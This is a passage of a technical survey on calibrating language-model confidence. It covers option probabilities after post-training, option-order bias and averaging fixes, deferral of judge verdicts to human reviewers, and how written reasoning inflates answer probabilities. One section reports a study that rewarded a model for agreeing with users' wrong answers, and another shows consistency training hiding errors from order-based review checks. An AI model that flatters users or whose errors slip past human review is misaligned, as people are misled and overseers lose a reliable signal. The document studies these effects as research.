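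A confidence score can be well calibrated after rescaling and still be of little use. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used the average entropy of the tokens in a chat model's replies as a confidence score. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled cases, cut the ECE from .182 to .021. But the AUROC was only .599, and the Brier score after rescaling was .247, barely better than the .25 that a constant confidence of .5 would get. The paper describes RLHF as preserving the order of the scores, but here that order carried little information about which replies were correct. Whole-reply entropy is also a different signal from option probabilities, which ranked errors much better in the stronger chat models tested by Plaut and colleagues.

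### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, damages option probabilities. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on prompts that contained a wrong answer. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and .2 for hedging, plus up to .5 for words that express certainty. The penalty strength β was .1, as in the illustration above. For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers and left a third copy unchanged.

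The three versions then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions. The ECE was .097 for the unchanged model, .099 after the neutral training and .103 after the sycophancy training. The .006 difference between the unchanged model and the sycophancy-trained one could easily be chance (p = .38), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse in the paper's title.

It doesn't show that agreement rewards are harmless either. The training was short, and beforehand the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts instead of accepting it. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but also attributes this resistance to instruction tuning, so the starting model's probabilities may already have been distorted. The test also used ordinary exam questions, whereas the reordering in the illustration would appear on questions where the user has expressed an opinion. That reordering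 would show up more clearly in the AUROC than in the ECE.

Sahoo also tried matrix scaling, which recalculates each option's score as a weighted sum of all four options' log-probabilities plus a constant. With 200 labelled questions, it reduced the ECE to .060 for the unchanged model, .037 after neutral training and .042 after sycophancy training. The unchanged model had the highest error of the three, which makes it doubtful that the gap between .042 and .037 reflects lasting damage from the reward, as Sahoo interprets it.

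### Confidence in an answer shown as the model's own

Post-training also teaches a model to play the assistant in a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that this makes it more confident in whatever the assistant has supposedly said. They showed the six post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how confident the model was in that answer. They tested all four options of each question, so the answer in the assistant's message was often one the model would not have chosen.

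Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was .158 for the self-judged probability of "True", .181 for stated percentages and .268 for phrases such as "somewhat high". Calibration was also worse, by .098, .179 and .261 respectively. The researchers therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for confidence. This requires no labels, retraining or access to the model's weights.

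The effect concerns a second question about a finished answer, so it doesn't directly change the probability of the original letter. It matters to developers who replace that probability with the model's own assessment, because a threshold chosen with one framing may be far off with the other. The researchers measured calibration and average confidence but not ranking. If confidence rose by a similar amount on right and wrong answers, the ranking would be largely unchanged.

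The same experiments cast doubt on whether asking models for their confidence avoids the effects of post-training. Post-training raised the average ECE of stated percentages from .39 to .61 with the chat template. The letters' probabilities had an average ECE of .22 with the same template, but the two results aren't fully comparable, because the models judged each option separately when stating percentages, and three of the four options were wrong.

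### Repairs that retrain the model

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, training on their choices can make the model choose it nearly every time. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

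Their main fix, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, is to fine-tune the model on exam questions with known answers, using the ordinary loss −log p(right letter). It needs 3,000 labelled questions and access to the model's weights. They tested it on four models chosen for their poor calibration, and compared it with temperature scaling. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the three datasets used for fine-tuning and on ARC-Challenge, which wasn't used for fine-tuning.

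| Model | Repair | ECE, same datasets | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | None | .195 | .121 |
| | Temperature scaling | .113 | .068 |
| | Fine-tuning | .024 | .069 |
| Vicuna 7B | None | .142 | .085 |
| | Temperature scaling | .060 | .022 |
| | Fine-tuning | .038 | .033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | None | .156 | .133 |
| | Temperature scaling | .067 | .116 |
| | Fine-tuning | .054 | .023 |
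| Mistral 7B | None | .201 | .132 |
| | Temperature scaling | .080 | .099 |
| | Fine-tuning | .065 | .042 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling for every model on the familiar datasets. On ARC-Challenge it did much better for two models and slightly worse for the other two. Accuracy rose a little, and the quality of the models' ordinary replies stayed about the same. Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROCs, so the gains may be larger for a developer who needs calibrated probabilities than for one who only needs a good ranking.

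Pushing harder for either accuracy or calibration hurt the other. Training the Llama model to predict the text of the questions as well raised its accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was .090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Training on that penalty alone moved the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

Repairing calibration can also harm the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards accurate stated confidence. The standard methods improved ECE and Brier score during training, but AUROC fell. A system that uses confidence only to choose cases for review could therefore perform worse after such a repair.

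Models can be retrained without labels, but the results are less dependable. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, had models generate ten replies per question and rewarded the ones with the most confident answers. On easy science questions, one training method reduced Gemma 2 2B's ECE from .161 to .051, while DPO on the same kind of preferences raised it to .188.

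### Using a base model to correct a chat model

Luo and colleagues use a base model as the reference, so they need neither labels nor retraining. They run the base model and the chat model on the same unlabelled questions, then choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. The developer needs the chat model's option probabilities, a reasonably calibrated base model and typical questions, but not the chat model's weights.

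The method uses only questions on which the two models choose the same option. Suppose the chat model picks B and the base model gives B only .10. The base model gives B so little because it puts more probability on another answer, but the chat model is usually more accurate and may well be right. With four options, whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than .25, the best-matching temperature is infinite, which would split the probability evenly. Including many such questions would make the chat model underconfident.

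On MMLU, the method reduced Gemma 3 12B's ECE from .237 to .086. Temperature scaling with labels reached .097, though it was held back by small labelled sets. The method also works with a base model that isn't the chat model's own predecessor. On medical exam questions, Gemma's 12-billion-parameter base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE from .212 to .070, and two smaller base models from other families reduced it to about .08. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) extended the idea and outperformed the methods it was compared with under four different prompts.

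Luo and colleagues also report that their correction helps with abstention, because accuracy above any given threshold was higher after it. The correction lowers the chat model's confidence, so fewer answers pass a threshold of, say, .90, and those that do are more likely to be right. But a developer could get nearly the same effect by raising the threshold on the original probabilities, since a single temperature changes their order very little. The correction does add a scale on which .90 means roughly 90%, so someone without labelled cases can set a threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the effort of reviews.

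## Whether the effect of option order can be removed

A single temperature treats every question alike, so it can't correct a distortion that depends on the order in which the developer listed the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model. The researchers asked it what type of energy a radiator gives off, and it chose A, which was "heat". When they rotated the options, it still chose A, which now stood for "electrical", "solar" or "light".

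The model may have a position bias, which favours whatever comes first, or a letter bias, which favours the token A. An ordinary prompt can't separate the two because A always comes first. Relabelling the options might remove a letter bias but would leave a position bias in place.

### Separating position from letter

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. Moving every right answer to A raised Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

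To find the cause, they measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four possible places of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. They then put the letters in random order, so that B might label the first option or the last, and any remaining preference for B had to be a letter bias. The standard deviation hardly changed, at 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, only position bias could remain, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0 points.

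Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias was a primary cause of the order effect and that position bias was less regular. Without letters, some models still had a pronounced position bias, and the variation rose slightly for two Llama 2 models on two benchmarks. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so they didn't recommend it as a remedy. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't help either.

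### How often reordering changes an answer

More recent models still change their answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four models each question in all four rotations of its options and counted an answer as changed unless the model chose the same option every time.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU answers changed (%) | ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | ARC-Challenge answers changed (%) |
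|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

More accurate models usually change their answers less when the options are reordered. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −.95 between accuracy and the share of changed answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) varied the number of options from 2 to 20 in models that work like the typed decision models described earlier. Answers changed more often as the list grew, though reordering mostly affected which of the few highest-ranked options the model chose.

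Models that judge pairs of replies can be even less stable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the two replies produced inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges sometimes changed their verdicts when they received the same prompt again, even at temperature 0. A developer should therefore repeat some prompts unchanged before attributing a change to order. Reordering can also alter the question. "All of the above" makes little sense at the top of a list, and *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) points out that shuffling breaks up logical sequences such as 0, 1, 2, 3.

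### Averaging over orders

The most thorough remedy is to ask the question in every possible order and average each option's probability, following the option as it moves from letter to letter:

P̄(option) = (1/m) Σ P(letter that stands for the option in order r)

The sum runs over the m orders. With n options there are n! orders, so using them all takes 2 calls for two options, 24 for four and 120 for five. The result can't depend on the original order, because every order contributes equally. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, found that summing over the orders raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on a reading test from 62.1% to 72.0%. For an 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 model that was much less sensitive to order, accuracy on another reading test rose only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

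For n options, averaging over rotations takes n calls and puts each option at each letter once. In the radiator example, "heat" received probabilities of .44, .44 and .32 in the three orders where the model chose something else. Each wrong option benefited from first place only once, so "heat" would still have the highest average over the four rotations. But rotations mostly keep the same options next to each other, so the average can still depend on the order the developer started with.

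For long lists, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer calls. It starts from an initial set of probabilities, keeps the top options whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, and rotates only those. If three of 20 options remain, the rotations take three calls instead of 20. This fits the finding that order mostly matters among the leading options, but if the first step wrongly drops an option, the rotations can't bring it back.

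With two options, the rotations cover every possible order. Suppose option X gets a probability of .80 when it comes first and .45 when it comes second. Its average is .625, so the system chooses X. A system that asked only once would have chosen whichever option came first.

### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe that needs only one call for most cases. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior preference for that letter times its belief in the option there:

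P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(option at i)

The method also assumes that neither the belief nor the prior changes when the options move. The prior covers position as well as letter, since the two move together in an ordinary prompt. Over a full set of rotations, every option appears at every letter once, so the beliefs contribute equally to each letter's total log-probability. What differs between letters is the prior, which the method recovers as

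prior(i) = exp(mean of log P(letter i)) / Σ exp(mean of log P(letter j))

where each mean is over the rotations and the sum runs over the letters. In the two-option example, A gets .80 in the first order and .55 in the second, when it stands for Y. B gets .20 and .45. The geometric means are .663 for A and .300 for B, which give priors of about .69 and .31. Dividing the observed probabilities by these priors and renormalizing gives X a probability of .64 in both orders.

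That calculation still took two calls. PriDe reduces the number of calls by estimating priors on a small share of the cases, such as 5%, and using their average for the rest. With four options, a 5% share comes to 1.15 calls per case, and the method needs no labels. It also assumes that the preference is similar across questions. If the average priors were .60 and .40, X would get .73 when first and .55 when second, so the order would no longer change the choice but would still affect the confidence. With average priors of .52 and .48, X would get only .47 when second, and the system would choose Y.

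The test by Ok and colleagues suggests that this last assumption often fails. On benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the right answer from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points, but the share of questions with changed answers stayed almost the same. They also asked each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplied each option's two probabilities. This reduced the accuracy gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the changes. PriDe can therefore make a benchmark score fairer without making individual answers more dependable, but a review trigger has to work on individual cases.

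### Whether a changed choice should go to a human

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common practice with judges of asking in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. A system with reviewers could send those cases to a person instead. In the example, this would override the cost formula if a review costs $5 and an error costs $12. The threshold for acting would then be .58, and the average is .625, so under the formula the system would act without a review.

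With two options, a separate rule for deferring when the choice changes with the order often makes no difference. If X has more than half of the probability in one order and less than half in the other, its arithmetic mean lies between .25 and .75, so confidence in the chosen option is below .75. By the cost formula, the threshold is at least .75 when an error costs at least four times as much as a review, so every changed choice already goes to a person. This doesn't hold for the normalized geometric mean. If X gets .999 when listed first and .49 when listed second, its arithmetic mean is about .74, but its normalized geometric mean is about .97, which could pass the threshold without review.

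When errors are less serious, the rule helps only if choices that change with option order are wrong more often than stable choices with the same average probability. A developer can check this on a calibration set by comparing cases with probabilities such as .80 and .45 to cases with probabilities such as .63 and .62.

Changed choices are less reliable overall. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small judges on 534 pairs of replies. The first verdict was right on 60–69% of the pairs where it stayed the same after swapping the order of the replies, and on 47–51% of those where it changed. The second range must be near 50%, since one of two opposite verdicts is always right. But many stable verdicts were also wrong. If a judge changes its verdict on 40% of pairs and is right on half of those and 65% of the rest, sending the changed verdicts to a person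 catches only about 49% of the errors, compared with 40% from reviewing the same number of pairs at random.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) compared disagreement between option orders with other confidence scores, using a very small model that answers questions about music recordings. The researchers gave the model 1,187 four-option questions in four orders each and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The entropy from a single order scored .293, the entropy of the probabilities averaged across orders .264, and disagreement between the orders .306. Disagreement did worst because the orders often disagreed on questions that the average got right. Averaging also raised accuracy from 55.7% to 59.2%, which probably explains most of its advantage over the single order.

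The first call can show which answers are likely to change when the options are reordered. In the multiple-choice tests by Ok and colleagues, the gap between the top two options in one order separated answers that changed from those that didn't with a median AUROC of .85. A developer could therefore make the extra calls only when the gap is small. This would work less well for the judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, which wrote brief reasoning before their verdicts. The gap between the two verdicts' logits predicted changes with AUROCs of only .52 to .74. A classifier trained on the judges' activations reached .62 to .85, but it requires access to the model's internals.

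### SCOPE, a two-order score for judges

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) builds a complete deferral method on the two-order average. The judge sees each pair of replies in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that the judge prefers a given reply. The score is the entropy of that average, which, with natural logarithms, is .69 when the average is .5 and 0 when the average is 0 or 1. The two-option example scores .66, close to the maximum, so SCOPE would treat it as very doubtful. SCOPE uses labelled pairs to choose a score threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target. This limit holds on average, for new pairs that resemble the labelled ones.

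The researchers tested four judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three human preference datasets: MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. They chose the threshold on half of the pairs, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table compares the top-option probability from one order with the two-order score. The last column shows the share of verdicts that SCOPE accepted at a target error rate of 10%.

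| Judge | Benchmark | ECE, one → two orders | AUROC, one → two orders | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MT-Bench | .239 → .143 | .658 → .685 | 24.6 |
| | RewardBench | .210 → .104 | .727 → .744 | 59.4 |
| | Chatbot Arena | .218 → .138 | .709 → .711 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MT-Bench | .234 → .174 | .704 → .777 | 50.4 |
| | RewardBench | .140 → .103 | .739 → .809 | 89.2 |
| | Chatbot Arena | .207 → .169 | .697 → .744 | 46.6 |
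| Qwen2.5 32B | MT-Bench | .198 → .172 | .706 → .729 | 50.2 |
| | RewardBench | .107 → .071 | .799 → .822 | 98.3 |
| | Chatbot Arena | .201 → .151 | .732 → .742 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MT-Bench | .185 → .145 | .741 → .744 | 54.3 |
| | RewardBench | .092 → .062 | .752 → .761 | 93.5 |
| | Chatbot Arena | .138 → .112 | .735 → .736 | 58.3 |

The ECE and AUROC both improved in all 12 comparisons. The ECE fell by .05 on average, partly because averaging two conflicting probabilities lowers an overconfident judge's confidence, which temperature scaling could also do. The AUROC rose by only .025 on average, and more than half of the total gain came from Qwen2.5 14B. For Llama 3.1 70B, the second call hardly improved the ranking. Accuracy also rose, by up to five percentage points, because averaging sometimes changed which reply was chosen.

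The judges' stated confidence had a lower ECE than the two-order score in seven of the 12 comparisons, but its AUROC was never above .502, so it would have been useless for choosing which verdicts to review.

At the 10% target, 9.7–9.9% of the verdicts SCOPE accepted were wrong. Accepting every verdict with a one-order probability above .90 would have let through 81–95% of the MT-Bench verdicts, and 18–25% of those would have been wrong. The number of verdicts SCOPE accepted depended heavily on the target, as these MT-Bench results show.

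| Target error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, Qwen2.5 7B (%) | 1.8 | 24.6 | 55.6 | 80.2 | 99.1 |
| Accepted, Llama 3.1 70B (%) | 7.2 | 54.3 | 79.0 | 95.0 | 100 |

At the 5% target, a person would have had to judge at least 93% of the pairs even with the larger model. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers left out pairs that people had rated as ties, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

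Badshah and colleagues also tried a simpler method that chose a threshold on labelled pairs without SCOPE's statistical correction. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, it accepted 10.2% of verdicts at the 10% target, while SCOPE accepted 24.6%. But the simpler method used the probability from only one option order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using the second order.

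### Training the model to ignore order

Training can remove the need to run each question in several option orders when a decision is made. Liusie and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce, in one call, a larger model's average over all orders. The training needs no labelled answers, but the larger model must first be run on every order of every training question.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used reinforcement learning instead. (This Zheng is not the lead author of the 2023 study.) They started from GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO treats the same question with its options reordered as an unrelated prompt, so the model can earn high rewards in one order while failing in another.

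The new method groups different orders of the same options. For four options it uses the four rotations and the reverse order, and for pairs of replies it uses both orders. Each sampled answer gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It gains another point if it agrees with the group's most common choice or, for pairs, with a corresponding answer from the other order, and loses a point if it disagrees. Training then compares each answer's reward with the group average, so an answer that does well only in a favourable order gets less credit.

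The researchers trained three models on human preferences and exam questions. After training, Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly on MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in both orders for 85.5% of pairs, up from 25.2%, and its accuracy rose from 59.6% to 75.1%. Ordinary GRPO achieved much of this improvement. In the paper's main comparison, it reached 80.6% agreement between orders, compared with 88.0% for the new method and 46.2% for PriDe.

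Some sensitivity remained after training, and for judges it came more from position than from letters. On JudgeBench, Llama gave the same verdict on 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but on 45.5% when only the order changed. The 2023 study's emphasis on letters may therefore not apply to long replies. The researchers didn't report AUROCs, so it is unclear whether a more consistent model's probabilities also better separate its correct answers from its errors.

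### Errors that survive every order

Averaging over option orders removes the effect of order, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in every order. If a model gives a false claim a probability of .95 in every order, the average is .95 and the system acts on the claim. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that when a model gave the same wrong answer in every order, all the confidence measures tested stayed high, at .65 to .89.

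Making answers more consistent across option orders can make consistent errors more common. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In these new cases, combining the orders removed the disagreement that might have alerted an overseer. Before the orders were combined, the model had chosen that wrong option more often than any other in about nine out of ten of these cases.

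Permutation-aware training had the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in both orders on 3.0% of the MT-Bench pairs before training and on 16.2% afterwards. The trained model made far fewer errors overall, but about two thirds of the remaining ones were the same in both orders, up from 7%. A rule that sends verdicts to a human when they change with the order would miss all of those, so a developer who trains a model to be consistent needs another way to find its errors.

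## Whether the signal survives when the model reasons first

Developers often have a model reason in writing before choosing an option, because this usually makes it more accurate on multi-step problems. Writing out the reasoning also changes what the option letter's probability measures. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model will almost certainly give C a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

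### One trace and many

The text a model writes before its answer is called a reasoning trace. After the trace r for a question x, a developer who reads the probability of A gets P(A | x, r), which depends on the trace as well as the question. The chance that the model ends up choosing A is an average over all the traces it could have written:

P(A | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(A | x, r)

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning traces for a question with two options. Seven end in A and three in B, and each gives a probability of .99 to the option it ends in. The average probability for A is then .7 × .99 + .3 × .01, or about .70. If the threshold for acting is .90, a system that uses a single trace always acts, and chooses B three times in ten, while a system that averages all ten sends the case to a person.

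The average has to use the same option's probability from every trace. Averaging the ten top-option probabilities would give .99 again, because each is the probability of whichever option its own trace reached.

The probability the model assigns when it answers without reasoning is also different. The model does less computation before choosing, so it may assign the highest probability to another option.

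*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered a comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, but a bias disrupted it. The answer's probability was significantly biased when the model had already mentioned that answer in its reasoning.

### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) reports the same problem. It used a model instead of people to judge which of two replies was less harmful. The model saw a conversation, a written principle and the two replies, marked (A) and (B). Its renormalized option probabilities were then used as labels to train a second model that scores replies. Without reasoning, the probabilities were fairly well calibrated and worked much better as labels than 0s and 1s. With reasoning, the model typically stated its preference before choosing a letter, so the probabilities were nearly always close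 to 0 or 1.

The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities, which means moving any value outside a range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and clamping to between 40% and 60% improved them further. The researchers used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the assistant they were training learned to give more extreme responses.

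Clamping limits the harm from overconfident labels, but it can't recover the uncertainty that the reasoning obscured. Probabilities of .70 and .99 both become .60, so a clamped score would be useless for choosing which cases to review. The researchers noted that graded labels would have required several reasoning traces per label. In a separate test on 438 pairs of replies, averaging the probabilities over five traces made the model slightly more accurate than using one trace.

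### Calibration on exam questions

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models twice on the MMLU exam questions. One prompt asked for only a letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. After reasoning, every model gave its chosen option a higher probability on average, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The table shows the ECE without and with reasoning, first on all questions and then on those where the model chose the same option both times.

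| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .11 → .28 | .06 → .21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | .11 → .29 | .06 → .21 |
| Mistral 7B | .31 → .38 | .22 → .29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .23 → .24 | .17 → .19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | .22 → .30 | .14 → .23 |
| GPT-4o mini | .21 → .18 | .12 → .14 |
| GPT-4o | .13 → .11 | .07 → .09 |

Across all questions, the ECE rose for five models and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It rose for all seven on questions where the answer stayed the same. Accuracy on those questions is identical under the two prompts, so the increase must come from changes in confidence. The overall drop for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini therefore probably reflects better answers.

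These results don't show that the ranking got worse, because wrong answers usually start with lower probabilities and can rise further without overtaking the right ones. Fu and colleagues also give an example in which a model chose a wrong option after coherent but mistaken reasoning. The model gave that option a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning, so small differences near 100% may still contain some information about correctness.

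### Whether the ranking gets worse

Welch and colleagues measured ranking directly, using models that answer questions about images. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, and depends little on accuracy. The table shows this ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, for the same model prompted to reason, and for a version trained to reason. Sampling agreement is based on ten answers.

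| Dataset | Ranking by the answer's probability | Ranking by sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets (breeds of cats and dogs) | .710 → .231 → .120 | .525 → .264 → .223 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | .525 → .241 → .110 | .436 → .478 → .502 |
| MMMU-Pro (professional questions) | .450 → .123 → .357 | .107 → .434 → .455 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | .432 → .219 → .011 | .345 → .684 → .767 |

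When the model reasoned first, the answer's probability became a worse guide to errors on every dataset. On MathVista, the version trained to reason was right 80% of the time, compared with 64% for direct answers, but its probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones only about as often as chance would. Prompting four models to reason also made this ranking worse in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

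Many of the answers in these tests were words or numbers rather than option letters. MMMU-Pro is the closest to the option-letter case, because its answers were a single token. Prompted reasoning greatly reduced ranking quality there too, but the version trained to reason kept most of the original quality.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied classifiers that label text "Safe" or "Unsafe". When allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of safe texts, a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe ones without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, and usually also the AUROC for telling unsafe texts from safe ones. The harm was mainly among the most confident verdicts, the ones a system would act on without asking a human. In one example, the probability of "Unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the model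 reasoned.

Models that judge other models' replies also lose their intermediate scores when they reason first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had GPT-4o rate replies from 1 to 9 and measured how widely the model spread its probability over the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was .103 without reasoning and .039 with it. When GPT-4o chose between two replies, the spread fell from .065 to .002, which leaves very little variation for setting a threshold.

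### Removing the answer from the reasoning

Welch and colleagues argue that the trace reaches a conclusion before the model writes its answer, so the answer is easy to predict even when it is wrong. They tested this by masking every mention of the final answer in the trace and recalculating that answer's probability. The answer stayed the same, so accuracy couldn't change. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

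| Ranking by the answer's probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning | .498 | .522 |
| With the full trace | .141 | .115 |
| With the answer masked in the trace | .475 | .200 |
| With random tokens masked | .210 | −.032 |

The test covered only questions where the trace mentioned the answer. On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, which strongly supports the explanation. On MathVista, it restored only about a fifth. A maths trace can determine the answer without stating it, for example by including "12 × 4" but not the result, so masking the answer may leave most of the effect in place. Masking may also damage calculations that the model needs, as the poor result with random masking suggests.

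Two other observations fit the explanation. Answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. On MathVista, the researchers stopped the reasoning at successive points and found that the final answer's probability rose by similar amounts whether the answer was right or wrong.

In an extreme case, the model reasoned and answered again in the same conversation, with its earlier attempts still visible. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1. A developer who asks a model to double-check its work should therefore start a new conversation, or the second probability will mostly reflect the model repeating itself.

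### Why sampling agreement held up

Sampling agreement avoids this problem because each sampled answer comes from its own reasoning trace. If the model could plausibly reason its way to either A or B, some traces will end in A and others in B, even if each one gives nearly all its probability to a single letter. When every trace does this, counting the answers is almost the same as averaging the option's probability across traces, as in the example with seven As and three Bs.

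Sampling doesn't help if the score doesn't measure whether the answers agree. Welch and colleagues also tested a score that averages the log-probability each sampled answer received after its own reasoning trace. When the model was prompted to reason on MathVista, this score's ranking quality fell from .440 to .279, while sampling agreement's rose from .345 to .684.

Sampling agreement improved with prompted reasoning in all 12 combinations of model and dataset outside Oxford Pets, but got worse for all four models on Oxford Pets. Recognizing a breed takes little reasoning, and the model may make the same visual mistake at the start of every trace. Sampling agreement also takes a lot of compute. The reasoning-trained Qwen model averaged 1,373 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten samples take nearly 14,000 tokens to score an answer that is usually one or two tokens long.

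An answer that 70% of samples agree on doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured agreement among 50 samples. Base models were well calibrated on maths when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it had only a modest lead. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on those problems and overconfident on a harder set.

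The paper's explanation is that pretraining can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. A model often can't do this for a problem it hasn't worked through yet. A developer who uses sampling agreement therefore still needs labelled cases to set the threshold.

### Stated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning can make the confidence a model states in words more reliable. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. All the models worked through each question, assessed their confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example,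 the reasoning version of GLM-4 had an AUROC of .777 and the ordinary version .675, although their accuracy was almost the same.

The researchers then stopped the reasoning at different points. In the reasoning models, stated confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on, but the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. The passages where the model considered alternatives and went back over its work seemed to matter most. Removing them from one model's traces lowered its AUROC on trivia from .782 to .734, and removing the whole trace lowered it to .689. Removing phrases such as "maybe" made the model more overconfident but raised the AUROC to .837, so those phrases helped calibration more than ranking.

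This is consistent with the results for answer probabilities. A trace may contain several rejected alternatives and still end clearly in A. The model can take those alternatives into account when it states its confidence, but the probability of the letter A only shows how well A follows from the end of the trace.

Even with this improvement, stated confidence is a weak review trigger on some tasks. On the non-maths questions in SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice set, the reasoning models' AUROCs were only .54 to .59. Yoon and colleagues didn't compare stated confidence with the letter's probability before reasoning, but Chegini and colleagues made a similar comparison in their safety tests, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With at most 1% of safe texts wrongly flagged, reasoning raised the share of unsafe texts caught using stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5%, but lowered the share caught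 using the label's probability from 30.6% to 16.8%. The label's probability without reasoning therefore caught about twice as many unsafe texts as either score with reasoning.

### Longer reasoning and doubt within the trace

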